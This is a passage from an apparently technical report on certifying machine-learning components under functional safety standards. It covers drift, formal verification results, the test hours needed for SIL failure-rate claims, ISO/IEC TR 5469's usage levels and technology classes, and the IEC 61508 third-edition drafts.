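A detector that passes every test in June may perform worse in December, when people in the warehouse wear hooded coats. This is data drift, a change in the inputs compared with the training data. Other causes that ISO/IEC mentions are different lighting and a replacement sensor with slightly different electrical characteristics. In concept drift, the right answer changes even if the inputs do not. For example, a model may judge how close a person can safely come to a robot. If the warehouse owner doubles the robot's speed, its braking distance roughly quadruples, and a person whom the model has learned to ignore at three metres may now be in danger.

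Conventional protection also suffers when conditions change. Britain's Health and Safety Executive traced a fifth of the incidents it studied to changes after commissioning, and there are no reports that those systems contained trained models. But engineers can write down what a laser scanner depends on, such as the robot's top speed and how well clothing reflects the beam, and maintenance staff can check those conditions. A trained model depends on whatever its training images had in common, and the developers may not know that few of those images showed hooded coats. Engineers can add a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs, but they must also show that the monitor works.

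A model that keeps learning in operation might adapt to the coats, but it would no longer be the model that the assessor approved. In its example classification, ISO/IEC allows learning in operation only where the AI has no effect on the safety function. Developers can easily meet this objection by freezing the model's parameters before release.

A fixed model cannot adapt to drift, so developers may have to retrain it. Under the safety lifecycle, each retraining is a modification, and engineers have to assess its effects before they install the new version. Because retraining can affect any of the model's behaviours, even a small update may require repeating much of the original testing.

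### Opacity and explanation

When conventional software makes the robot brake for no apparent reason, engineers can trace the decision back through the code. With a complex trained model, they can read every parameter and still not understand the decision. This makes accidents harder to investigate. It also makes good test results harder to trust, because engineers who don't know why a model succeeds can't tell whether it will keep succeeding. The robot's detector might have passed its tests only because everyone in the images wore a yellow vest.

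Explanation methods can sometimes expose such a mistake. RISE, one method that ISO/IEC cites, repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the score changes. It produces a map of the areas that influenced the answer, without access to the inside of the model. If the map highlights the vest and not the body, the developers have found a defect that their tests missed. But ISO/IEC cautions that an explanation can be clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete. Making a model easier to explain may also make it less accurate.

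Some newer methods, such as the one *FAME* (2026) presents for neural networks, aim for explanations with a mathematical guarantee. In general, a formal minimal explanation of an image is a set of pixels that guarantees the model's answer however the other pixels change within set limits, and that loses this guarantee if any pixel is removed from the set. This would prove which pixels were sufficient for the detector to find a person in one image, but would not show engineers what the model generally treats as a person. Finding such a set requires the same kinds of calculation as formal verification, so it is also difficult for large networks.

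### What formal verification can prove

In formal verification, a program tries to prove mathematically that a network meets a requirement for every input in a range. A common method is to calculate limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer. In the two-neuron network, for all contrasts from −0.9 to −0.75, the first neuron stays at 0 and the second stays between 0.15 and 0.3, so the score never falls below 0.1 and the robot always brakes. For the wider range from −0.9 to −0.3, the lower limit on the score is 0, so the program cannot prove that the robot always brakes. It then splits the range. It proves that the robot brakes from −0.9 to −0.7, and in the rest it can find the person in grey, whom two tests with full coverage of the network had missed.

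In larger networks the limits become looser with each layer, and the program may have to split the range so often that it runs out of time. The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN, a program developed mainly at the University of Illinois, on selected tasks in the 2026 competition, which it won. A violation is an input for which the program showed that the network breaks the requirement.

| Task | Network | Requirement | Result |
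|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Written rules for ranges of inputs | 139 proofs and 47 violations in 186 cases |
| Safety of controllers (cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, 2 to 6 inputs | Safety conditions hold in every state within set limits | 6 proofs and 6 violations in 12 cases |
| Image recognition (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters | Same answer after small pixel changes | 18 proofs in 18 cases |
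| Object detection (simplified YOLO) | Reduced network, 52 × 52 pixels | At least one detection of the object remains | 66 proofs in 72 cases |
| Image recognition (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Same answer if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 of its range | 123 proofs in 200 cases |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera (MetaRoom) | 466,000 to 7.4 million parameters | Same answer after a tiny camera movement | 93 proofs and 6 violations in 100 cases |

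Verification works best where engineers can write the requirement in terms of a few inputs. ACAS Xu advises aircraft which way to turn, and its developers had rules for that advice, so the program could either prove each rule or find a violation, with less than two minutes for each case. The proofs for the controller tasks go further because they cover every state within the chosen limits. If the reactor's optimiser were a small network with few inputs, engineers could try to prove that it never sets a high temperature target while the cooling flow is low. Terrier reports an industrial success of this kind with a model that detects broken anchor lines on offshore drilling platforms.

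For the robot's camera, nobody can give the program a rule that begins "for every image that contains a person". Researchers prove something weaker, usually that the model's answer for one chosen image stays the same after small changes to that image. O'Brien distinguishes an image's pixels from its meaning. If a person takes one step to the left, the meaning hardly changes, but many pixel values change a lot and a proof about the first image no longer applies. The MetaRoom task allows the camera to move by about 0.01 mm or turn by 0.00025 degrees. A robot travelling at one metre per second moves 0.01 mm in a hundred-thousandth of a second.

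The VGG-16 result shows that size alone does not prevent a proof, but each of the 18 cases concerns one image, and some allow only one pixel to change. The YOLO task is closest to the robot's detector, but its designers replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one. *LipSSD* (2026), a study of attack-resistant object detectors, describes existing formal verification of such detectors as "not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets".

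Vision transformers, a newer type of network, are especially difficult to verify. Ordinary ones have tens of millions of parameters, while those in the competition had at most 76,000. One program produced proofs for 123 of the 200 cases, and another, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. The task excluded the easiest cases, so 123 out of 200 is not a general success rate. It also excluded images for which a violation had been found, so it is unlikely to expose a false proof.

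Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but it then makes more mistakes. Ladner and colleagues report that one such network was right about 83.5% of the small photographs it was tested on. For 66.0% of them, the program could also prove that the answer stayed right if each pixel value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A network trained for a limit of 8/255 was right about 57.2% of the images, and the program could prove this for 35.5% at that limit. A detector with that accuracy would be useless on the robot, even if engineers could prove many of its answers.

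The verification programs also have faults. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, and one from the winner, that were wrong or lacked a valid example. Many programs also assume exact arithmetic, but the robot's computer rounds its results. A developer who relies on a proof in a safety case therefore needs evidence about the program that produced it and the computer that will run the model. The organisers want the programs to eventually produce proofs that others can check.

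Formal verification can already address much of the objection for a small controller with written rules. For a network that processes camera images, it mainly addresses the objection about small input changes, and only for images that someone has chosen. It doesn't supply the missing specification or prevent operating conditions from drifting. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) called the verification of neural networks an open problem, and the 2026 organisers repeated this. Terrier points out that critics in 1979 expected the formal verification of ordinary programs to fail, yet certification rules in aviation, rail and nuclear power now recommend it. The methods for networks may also improve, but engineers will still need to specify a requirement to prove.

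### Which objections apply to simpler AI

AI also includes methods much simpler than neural networks. ISO/IEC's examples include linear formulas and logical rules. It says developers can follow existing functional safety standards if engineers set the parameters by hand, using their knowledge of the application. The same can apply to parameters fitted to data, if engineers can analyse and verify them afterwards.

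Suppose the reactor's optimiser is a linear formula with six inputs and six coefficients. Engineers can compare each coefficient with what they know about the reaction, even if a program fitted the coefficients to plant records. The highest and lowest outputs of a linear formula always occur where every input is at one of its limits, so engineers can find the full range of temperature targets with 64 calculations (2⁶). A small change in an input causes only a proportionate change in the target. Engineers therefore have no reason to reject this optimiser for opacity, poor test coverage or erratic responses to small changes, which are problems of complex models.

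Symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules, falls in between. Engineers can read each rule, but according to Terrier these systems often lack a specification of what the rules should achieve together, and may contain too many rules to check easily. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, become too complex to understand in many real applications. Engineers can avoid some of these problems by writing the specification and planning the verification before they build the system.

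Drift can affect any system that depends on assumptions about its surroundings, including conventional software and the linear optimiser. It is a greater concern for models fitted to data, because those assumptions may not be written down. The objection to continued learning applies only to systems that change in service, including those with simple models. If the optimiser keeps adjusting its six coefficients, the 64 calculations describe only the version the engineers checked.

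The IET panel's 2022 statement that AI software is too complex for detailed requirements is therefore too broad. It applies to the robot's camera, but engineers could write detailed requirements for the linear optimiser and check them with ordinary methods.

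## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

Engineers who cannot review a trained model line by line or prove how it will behave can still test it and count its mistakes. AI developers usually report the result as accuracy, the share of test cases the model gets right. A safety integrity level instead limits dangerous failures per hour or per demand, and a model with 99.9% accuracy can still exceed that limit many times over.

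### Accuracy and failure rate

Suppose the warehouse robot detects 99.9% of the people who step into its path, and ten people do so every hour. It misses one person in a thousand, or one every 100 hours. SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, so the robot fails 10,000 times too often. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, turn this comparison into a requirement. They use a formula from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people:

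P > 1 − L ÷ D

P is the probability that the model's output is safe, L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour, and D is the number of demands per hour. For the robot, L is 0.000001 and D is 10, so P must be above 0.9999999, which means the robot may miss at most one person in ten million.

Accuracy also doesn't show which cases the model gets wrong. A detector that makes 100 mistakes on 100,000 test images is 99.9% accurate. But if all 100 mistakes are among the 1,000 images of crouching people, it misses the person in a tenth of those images. ISO/IEC warns that a single metric can obscure safety issues, and that better accuracy is not generally enough to ensure the required safety properties.

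The measured failure rate also depends on the mix of test cases. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) weights each error by how often its input occurs in use, which makes the error rate equal to IEC 61508's probability of failure on demand. In the example, crouching people make up 1% of the test images. If they make up 10% of the people the robot meets, because staff often pick goods from low shelves, the robot misses 1% of people instead of 0.1%. Salay and colleagues write in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) that developers can only estimate a model's true error rate statistically, and that the rate in operation may differ from the true rate too.

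### Three million hours without a failure

The most favourable test result is no dangerous failure at all. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of getting through n hours without one is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after such a test, engineers commonly look for the rate at which only one test in 20 would end without a failure:

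e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. Setting 3 ÷ n equal to the highest rate a SIL allows gives the test length needed for that SIL.

| SIL | Highest rate per hour | Failure-free hours | One robot, running continuously | Fleet of 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
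| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,425 years | 3.4 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,250 years | 34 years |

*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) also gives 300,000 hours for SIL 1. Their 2020 paper on AI gives 3 million hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The SIL 4 figure fits the formula, but the SIL 1 figure is ten times too high and is probably a slip.

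If the robot's other parts leave the model an allowance of only 0.6 failures per million hours, the test takes 5 million hours. A single failure during the test also makes it longer. For a limit of one failure per million hours, the required time rises from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million. Developers would probably retrain the model after a failure, though, and start counting again.

For a function in low-demand mode, engineers count demands rather than hours. The reactor's pressure trip is allowed to fail on one demand in 200, so if a trained model decided when to trip, it would have to handle 600 demands without a failure. At one real demand every ten years, that would take 6,000 years. But engineers can simulate 600 varied pressure rises far sooner, so testing is more realistic for this trip than for the robot.

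### When failure-free hours count for less

The formula is valid only under conditions that developers can easily violate. Schäbe and Braband require the test environment to be typical of the intended use and the component to stay the same. They also require that every failure be observable and that all failures and hours of use be recorded.

Software that worked in one environment can fail in another. The engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused navigation software that Schäbe and Braband assume had worked without error on all 116 Ariane 4 flights. On the first Ariane 5 flight, in 1996, greater horizontal acceleration crashed both the primary computer and its backup. A robot fleet can have the same problem if it collects its 3 million hours in summer, or mostly at night in empty aisles.

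Conditions can also change while the equipment stays in the same place. Schäbe and Braband roughly estimate that the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had run for 50,000 hours without an accident by June 1985. For that record, the formula gives an upper limit of 6 failures per 100,000 hours. Over roughly the next 50,000 hours, patients received massive overdoses in six incidents, a rate twice that limit. One of the faults appeared only when operators entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds. They needed practice to type that fast, so the fault was very unlikely to appear in the early hours of use.

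Failures of a person detector are also easy to overlook. If the robot fails to detect someone who then steps aside, there is no accident and the failure may go unreported. The developers would need an independent way to find such cases, such as having people review recordings from a second sensor.

Errors that repeat from one camera frame to the next cause a different problem. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center studied a camera system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. The system may miss a sign on no more than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. It takes 12 images and confirms a sign if the model finds it in at least six. Pai calculates that the model may miss the sign in up to 10% of images. If the errors are independent, the probability of seven or more misses in 12 images is about 0.00005,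 a quarter of the system's limit.

But successive images show the same sign from almost the same angle in the same light. In the worst case, if the model misses the sign in one image, it misses it in all 12. The probability of missing the sign is then 10%, 500 times the limit. Even if only one sign in 100 causes such persistent errors, perhaps because snow covers part of it, the probability is still 50 times the limit.

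The same mistake can make a test seem larger than it is. Pai calculates that developers need at least 26,393 independent images to measure the model's error rate precisely enough. A camera that takes ten images a second collects that many in 44 minutes, but most would be nearly identical. For the warehouse robot, developers should count separate encounters with people and check that these differ in clothing, posture and lighting.

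Once a model is retrained, its earlier operating hours no longer count as evidence. Schäbe and Braband say that after a bug fix engineers usually have to treat the software as a different component. Morikawa and Matsubara reach the same conclusion for trained models, because evidence from past use requires an identical program file. If the developers retrain the robot's detector every month, a fleet of 1,000 robots collects only 730,000 hours for each version. If no failures occur, those hours support an upper limit of about 4 failures per million hours, which is enough for SIL 1 but not for SIL 2.

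### The limits that researchers identified in 1993

Two papers from 1993 set out how quickly testing becomes impractical for very reliable software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

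Butler and Finelli then examined two shortcuts. In the first, programmers fix each bug they find and use the trend to predict the reliability of the corrected program. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to find.

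In the second shortcut, separate teams write three versions of the program, and the system follows the majority. Suppose each version runs once a second and is wrong once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they don't, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Developers who combine several trained models have the same problem, especially if they train the models on the same images.

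Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a person with no previous opinion about a program should believe after a test without failures. After t₀ failure-free hours, they put the chance of getting through another t hours at

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

The chance of doubling the failure-free period is therefore always one half. After 3 million failure-free hours, the robot's chance of running another million without failure would be three quarters. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, engineers would have to test for a billion hours without failure or have strong evidence from other sources. Littlewood and Strigini found that a development method's good track record helps only modestly. If a method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is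 11/12.

They also showed that finding and fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly. In data from a command and control system, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Programmers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later fixes prevent fewer failures. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and engineers can't put an upper limit on the harm it might do.

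Some SILs remain testable despite these arguments. Butler and Finelli considered failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the range of SIL 3 and SIL 4. SIL 2 allows rates up to ten times higher, and a large robot fleet could complete the test needed in four months if the conditions held. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. The failure rate engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence they can collect.

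By 2011, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so Littlewood and Strigini worried less about the number of test hours and more about whether engineers can trust the simulator and the program that decides which answers are right. A developer could simulate 3 million hours of warehouse traffic, but if every simulated person walks upright, the test gives little evidence of how the system handles people who crouch. ISO/IEC therefore asks for evidence that simulated results match real ones.

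Supporters of AI can fairly point out that most conventional safety software has not passed such a test either. Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what dependability follows from the practices recommended for a given SIL. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard's software part highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at SIL 4, while another part notes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

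The detector still needs testing despite this comparison. A camera model lacks much of the other evidence available for conventional software, so its safety argument depends more on test results.

### Can a trained model have a random failure rate?

Braband and Schäbe propose counting a model's errors against the budget for random failures. Their example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" based on one measurement. At SIL 1, the system's probability of failure on demand may be up to 0.1, and they allot 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the AI. Half of the AI's share covers wrong classifications, and the other half covers the chance that a limited sample of data has given misleading estimates. They admit that even this example needs complicated mathematics. It also assumes that the measurements follow a normal distribution, and nobody has a comparably simple description of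 camera images.

Others have made similar proposals. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) suggests treating a model like hardware whose probability of failure varies with temperature. Putzer proposed a measure called λ_AI in a 2019 talk at a German functional safety conference. Braband and Schäbe describe λ_AI as similar to a hazard rate, but complain that he gave no concise definition. The definition matters because one missed image per million hours is quite different from one missed person or one injury per million hours.

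Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security company Trail of Bits, rejects this approach in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). She argues that software failures are systematic, and that this objection applies even more strongly to machine learning. In her view, measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and fails to uncover the design problems that cause the failures. By contrast, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes all machine learning models as inherently stochastic and therefore subject to random errors.

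Separating the cause of an error from its timing resolves much of this disagreement. A fixed model's mistakes have systematic causes, but they occur at unpredictable times because people appear in front of the robot in unpredictable clothes and postures. Butler and Finelli had already described conventional software this way. Pai uses the same reasoning to assign a deterministic model a probability of failure in a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a hazard. He acknowledges that this departs from normal aviation practice, where engineers leave software errors out of such calculations.

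Khlaaf's claim of infeasibility is therefore too broad. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. At SIL 1, and sometimes at SIL 2, the necessary testing may be feasible. Khlaaf's other objection is stronger. Developers could measure a rate of one miss per million hours without learning that all the misses involve people on ladders, or how to prevent them.

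A model's failure rate is also less stable than a relay's, because it can change as soon as warehouse workers get new uniforms. An assessor should therefore accept a failure rate for the robot's detector only for one version of the model and a stated environment, and should still expect the developers to investigate every error they find.

### What driverless fleets can show

Driverless taxis can accumulate far more operating hours than a typical factory machine. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by the taxi company Waymo, compared the company's cars with human drivers in the same areas. By the end of January 2025, the cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They had significantly fewer injury crashes, including 96% fewer with other vehicles at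 intersections. Waymo has an interest in the result, although the crash data came from reports that American regulators require.

At an assumed average speed of 20 miles per hour, the distance took about 2.8 million hours to drive. Even if none of the taxis had failed dangerously, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1.06 per million hours, slightly too high for SIL 2. The taxis did have some injury crashes, but a crash is not the same as a dangerous failure. Another driver may hit a taxi that is working correctly, and a taxi that fails to detect a pedestrian may not crash because the pedestrian jumps out of the way.

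The study also compares whole cars with human drivers. It is good evidence that these cars can cause fewer injuries than people do on those roads. A SIL concerns one safety function, and the tolerable risk behind it may be much lower than the risk from a human driver. To use fleet records for a SIL claim, a company would have to define a dangerous failure of one function, such as not braking for a pedestrian. It would then have to search its recordings for every such failure, including those that hurt nobody, and count the hours separately for each software version.

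## Sorting uses of AI by their role and by how well they can be verified

An AI's mistakes matter less if no safety function depends on it, and some AI is far easier to check than the rest. ISO/IEC TR 5469 therefore classifies each use of AI by its role, which gives the usage level, and by how far known methods can show the technique to be safe, which gives the AI technology class.

TR 5469 is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements, and ISO/IEC presents the scheme as an example. Developers therefore cannot claim to comply with the scheme, and an assessor has no formal ground for rejecting a design because of the design's grade alone. The scheme has become more important since the committee revising IEC 61508 adopted its classes.

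### Usage levels

Levels A1 and A2 cover AI that is used in the safety-related system itself. Engineers assign A1 if the AI allows the system's function to make decisions automatically, and A2 if it does not. ISO/IEC gives diagnostics as an example of A2.

Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that developers use only while they build the safety-related system. B1 applies if the function they are building can make decisions automatically, and B2 applies if it cannot.

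Level C covers AI that can affect a safety function indirectly without being part of it, for example by changing how often the function has to act. It also covers AI that clearly adds protection, provided that the risk would remain acceptable if the AI failed. If the warehouse owner keeps the robot's laser scanner as the safety function and adds a camera for extra protection, the camera is at level C.

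Level D is for AI that is not part of a safety function and has no effect on one, because engineers have sufficiently segregated it and controlled its behaviour. For example, they might run it in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can access on its computer.

### Technology classes

The class depends on the properties that the AI needs, such as predictable behaviour. Engineers choose these properties for each application.

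Class I covers AI that developers can build and review with existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards meet only some of the needs, but engineers can identify additional methods, such as extra verification and validation, that meet the rest. In class III, existing standards are not enough, and engineers know of no additional methods that would meet the remaining needs.

A technique's class can therefore vary between applications and change over time. ISO/IEC notes that the additional methods work better in some applications than in others. Its definition of class II also refers to the "necessary risk reduction", which depends on the SIL. If a fleet test can support SIL 1 for the robot's person detector but not SIL 3, engineers could reasonably put the same detector in class II for a SIL 1 function and class III for a SIL 3 function. New methods can also move an unchanged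 technique from class III to class II.

One component can contain elements of different classes. A neural network runs on software libraries written in an ordinary programming language. Developers can review those libraries under IEC 61508, so they can be class I, but the trained model that uses them is more likely to be class II or III. Even a thorough review of the libraries therefore doesn't show how well the model detects people.

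### From the two grades to a result

The definitions lead to a short series of questions:

1. Do developers use the AI only while they build the safety-related system? If so, the level is B1 or B2, depending on whether the finished function can decide automatically.
2. If the AI runs in service, is it part of the safety-related system? If so, the level is A1 or A2.
3. If it is not, can it still affect a safety function? If it can, the level is C. If engineers can show that it cannot, the level is D and they can stop, because the class makes no difference there.
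4. At every other level, can developers build and review the AI with existing functional safety standards? If so, it is class I.
5. If they cannot, do they know additional methods that would achieve the necessary risk reduction? If so, it is class II, and otherwise class III.

The two grades then determine how developers can proceed.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning in operation |
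|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, automated decisions possible | Existing standards | Appropriate set of requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, no automated decisions | Existing standards | Appropriate set of requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
| B1 | Development only, finished function can decide automatically | Existing standards | Appropriate set of requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
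| B2 | Development only, finished function cannot decide automatically | Existing standards | Appropriate set of requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, indirect effect possible | Existing standards | Appropriate set of requirements | No adequate methods known | No |
| D | Outside the safety function, no effect on it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards | Possible |

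The most important result is in the class III column. When ISO/IEC published the report in 2024, it knew of no adequate methods for class III at any level except D. The report does not ban class III AI at the other levels. Developers can choose a technique they can check instead, isolate the AI well enough to reach level D, or try to develop the missing methods and convince an assessor that they work.

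Levels A1 to C also allow the AI to learn only during development. If the reactor's optimiser adjusts its own coefficients every night, it does not fit level C, even if its formula is simple enough for class I. The plant's engineers would have to refit the coefficients themselves and treat the result as a modification.

The scheme has six usage levels, but the entries for A1 to C are identical. The differences between these levels matter only in class II, where engineers have to work out suitable requirements for each level. To do this, they apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards and further considerations that ISO/IEC draws from the literature.

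The identical entries treat the bonus camera oddly. If its model is class III, no adequate methods are known, just as if the camera were the robot's only protection. Yet nobody relies on this camera to achieve the required SIL, so an engineer could fairly argue that the entry should carry little weight here, and that ruling out new hazards and interference with the scanner is enough. The scheme would be clearer if it separated AI that can increase the number of demands from AI that only adds protection.

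### Six uses and their disputed grades

The table applies the definitions to six invented uses. Some of the grades are open to dispute.

| Use | Level | Class | How developers can proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule with hand-checked coefficients in the reactor's trip | A1 | I | Existing standards |
| Person-detecting camera that stops the robot | A1 | II or III | Appropriate set of requirements, or no adequate methods known |
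| AI that warns technicians of a sticking trip valve | A2 | Probably II | Appropriate set of requirements |
| Reactor optimiser | C | I, II or III, depending on the model | Depends on the class |
| Language model that writes code for the trip | B1 | III, arguably II | No adequate methods known, or appropriate set of requirements |
| Reporting tool that receives plant data over a one-way link | D | Any | Existing standards |

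**The linear rule.** Suppose the trip closes the feed valve when a weighted sum of the pressure and its rate of rise exceeds a limit. Many engineers would not call this AI, but the ISO/IEC definition of an AI model covers any mathematical representation of a process. Whether the rule counts as AI makes no difference under this scheme, because the existing standards apply to class I anyway. It matters more under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, if the assessor reads the advice against AI broadly.

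The camera model should be uncontroversial as level A1, since the robot stops only if the model detects the person. Its class is harder to agree on. One engineer may choose class III because the developers cannot specify what a person looks like or review the parameters. Another may choose class II because the robot works in one well-lit building, staff wear uniforms, and the developers can combine a long fleet test with images chosen for each hazard. ISO/IEC expects deep learning models to be in class II or III but gives no threshold between them.

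The developers should not settle this dispute by choosing the more convenient class, because the outcome determines whether the project has a recognised way forward. An engineer who argues for class II should have to name each missing property, the method that supplies it, and the evidence that the method works at the required SIL. A promise of extensive testing is not enough, given how long such testing can take.

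Suppose a model analyses how the trip valve moves during small test strokes and warns technicians when the valve begins to stick. The model makes no automated decision, so the level is A2. But ISO/IEC cautions that the evaluation can change with the importance of the diagnosis.

For example, with yearly tests, the reactor trip's average probability of failure is 0.0044, just under the limit of 0.005. If the owner tests only every two years, it rises to 0.0088, which exceeds the limit. If the owner then claims that the AI finds half of the hidden failures soon after they occur, the calculated probability returns to 0.0044, but this result depends on the AI. If the AI finds none of them, the probability is still 0.0088 and the trip fails to meet the limit.

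If the owner keeps the yearly tests, the AI only adds protection, and an engineer could argue for level C. If the model can shut the reactor down by itself when it suspects a fault, the level becomes A1. The same model can therefore have three levels, depending on how the owner uses its output. Engineers will also have to consider the third edition of IEC 61508, which introduces requirements on diagnostic functions.

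**The optimiser** fits level C because its mistakes can cause demands on the trip. If it raises the demand rate from 0.1 to 0.4 a year, the trip must fail on no more than one demand in 800, instead of one in 200. Technicians would then have to test the trip about every 15 weeks.

Another engineer might claim level D because a conventional limiter restricts the optimiser's temperature targets and the trip has its own sensors. The argument could succeed only if the optimiser cannot raise the demand rate within those limits, because ISO/IEC uses a change in the demand rate as its example of level C. The dispute matters most if the optimiser is a large neural network in class III, because the developers can proceed at level D but have no known adequate methods at level C. If the optimiser is a small network and formal verification can prove the necessary limits on its output, class II is more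 plausible and the developers don't need to reach level D to proceed.

**The code-writing assistant** is at level B1 because the trip it helps program closes the feed valve without human approval. Some engineers would choose B2 because a programmer accepts or rejects every suggestion, but the definition concerns decisions made by the finished function. B2 would fit if the assistant wrote software that only displayed the valve's position.

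Developers cannot build or review a large language model under existing functional safety standards, which suggests class III unless they can name additional methods. They can argue for class II on the grounds that they can review and test the code the model writes like any other code. This argument is stronger here than for the camera, because an engineer can inspect the code before the trip runs it, whereas the robot acts on the camera's decisions before anyone can inspect them. The argument still depends on how many of the assistant's errors review and testing would find.

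The reporting tool receives a copy of the plant data, cannot send anything back, and writes a monthly report for managers. At level D, it may be a model of any class and may keep learning. If maintenance staff start using its reports to decide how often to test the trip, a wrong report could lead them to test too rarely and leave a fault undiscovered for longer. The stronger case is then for moving the tool to level C, even though the network link is still one-way, because level D requires that the AI has no effect on the safety function, and here it can affect that function through the staff. Owners should therefore check the level again whenever someone finds a new use for the tool.

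### How the third edition of IEC 61508 uses the classes

IEC's committee adopted the three classes under the name "software technology class" and left the usage levels out of the scope provisions on AI. The draft of Part 4 (IEC, 2025) adds definitions of the classes, but the drafts of Parts 1 and 3 differ on which classes the standard covers.

In the draft of Part 1, the general requirements, IEC (2025) applies the standard to class I, and to class II in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned technical specification. The provision does not mention class III, and a note adds only that engineers can apply the concept of a SIL to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore offer a processor for SIL 3 functions even if customers run a class III model on it, but the processor's rating would not be evidence about the model.

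In the draft of Part 3, which covers software, IEC applies the standard to classes I, II and III and mentions TS 22440 only in a note. The two drafts also refer to different clause numbers for the class definitions. This suggests that the editors had not fully coordinated the drafts, so the difference in coverage may also be a mistake.

On a cautious reading of the draft of Part 3, developers still cannot justify a class III model under the standard. A developer could read the draft as permission to use one, but that reading is weak because a standard can apply to software that fails to meet it. By definition, developers cannot build a class III model with existing functional safety standards, so applying such a standard to the model would normally lead to rejection. IEC also requires readers to use Part 3 together with Part 1, which requires the additional specification for class II and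 omits class III.

The drafts contain few new rules for AI itself. In the foreword to the Part 3 draft, IEC limits AI requirements to references to external guidance. Judging by its headings, an annex on "data driven systems" covers systems with configurable parameters rather than machine learning. The new annex on software tools used during development may matter more in practice, since it contains requirements for a group of tools that can include AI at levels B1 and B2.

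### The vote and the final wording

The votes on Parts 1 and 3 are open until 13 November 2026. IEC registered the final text of Part 4, which contains the definitions, on 1 June and scheduled the final draft for 24 August.

IEC's summary of the final draft of Part 1 still includes a clarification on AI as a "software technology class", but it does not repeat which classes the standard covers. IEC's summary for Part 3 no longer mentions AI, although the foreword to the 2025 draft listed it as the first technical change. The committee may have removed the conflicting provision or just shortened the summary. Developers should therefore not base a contract on the 2025 wording of either part.

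TS 22440 is less advanced. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, a proposal published by the British standards body. The specification has three parts:

- Part 1 contains requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body, lists it as a project and describes it as a document to use together with functional safety standards.
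- Part 2 contains guidance, which BSI's proposal applies to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning.
- Part 3 contains examples of application. It was a committee draft when the comment period closed on 10 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue entry.

A committee draft normally needs another round of voting before publication. If IEC 61508 appears in early 2027, as The 61508 Association expects, it may well appear before all of TS 22440 is published. A delay to Part 1 of the specification would be more serious than a delay to the examples, because developers need Part 1's requirements for class II.

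### If the base standard appears first

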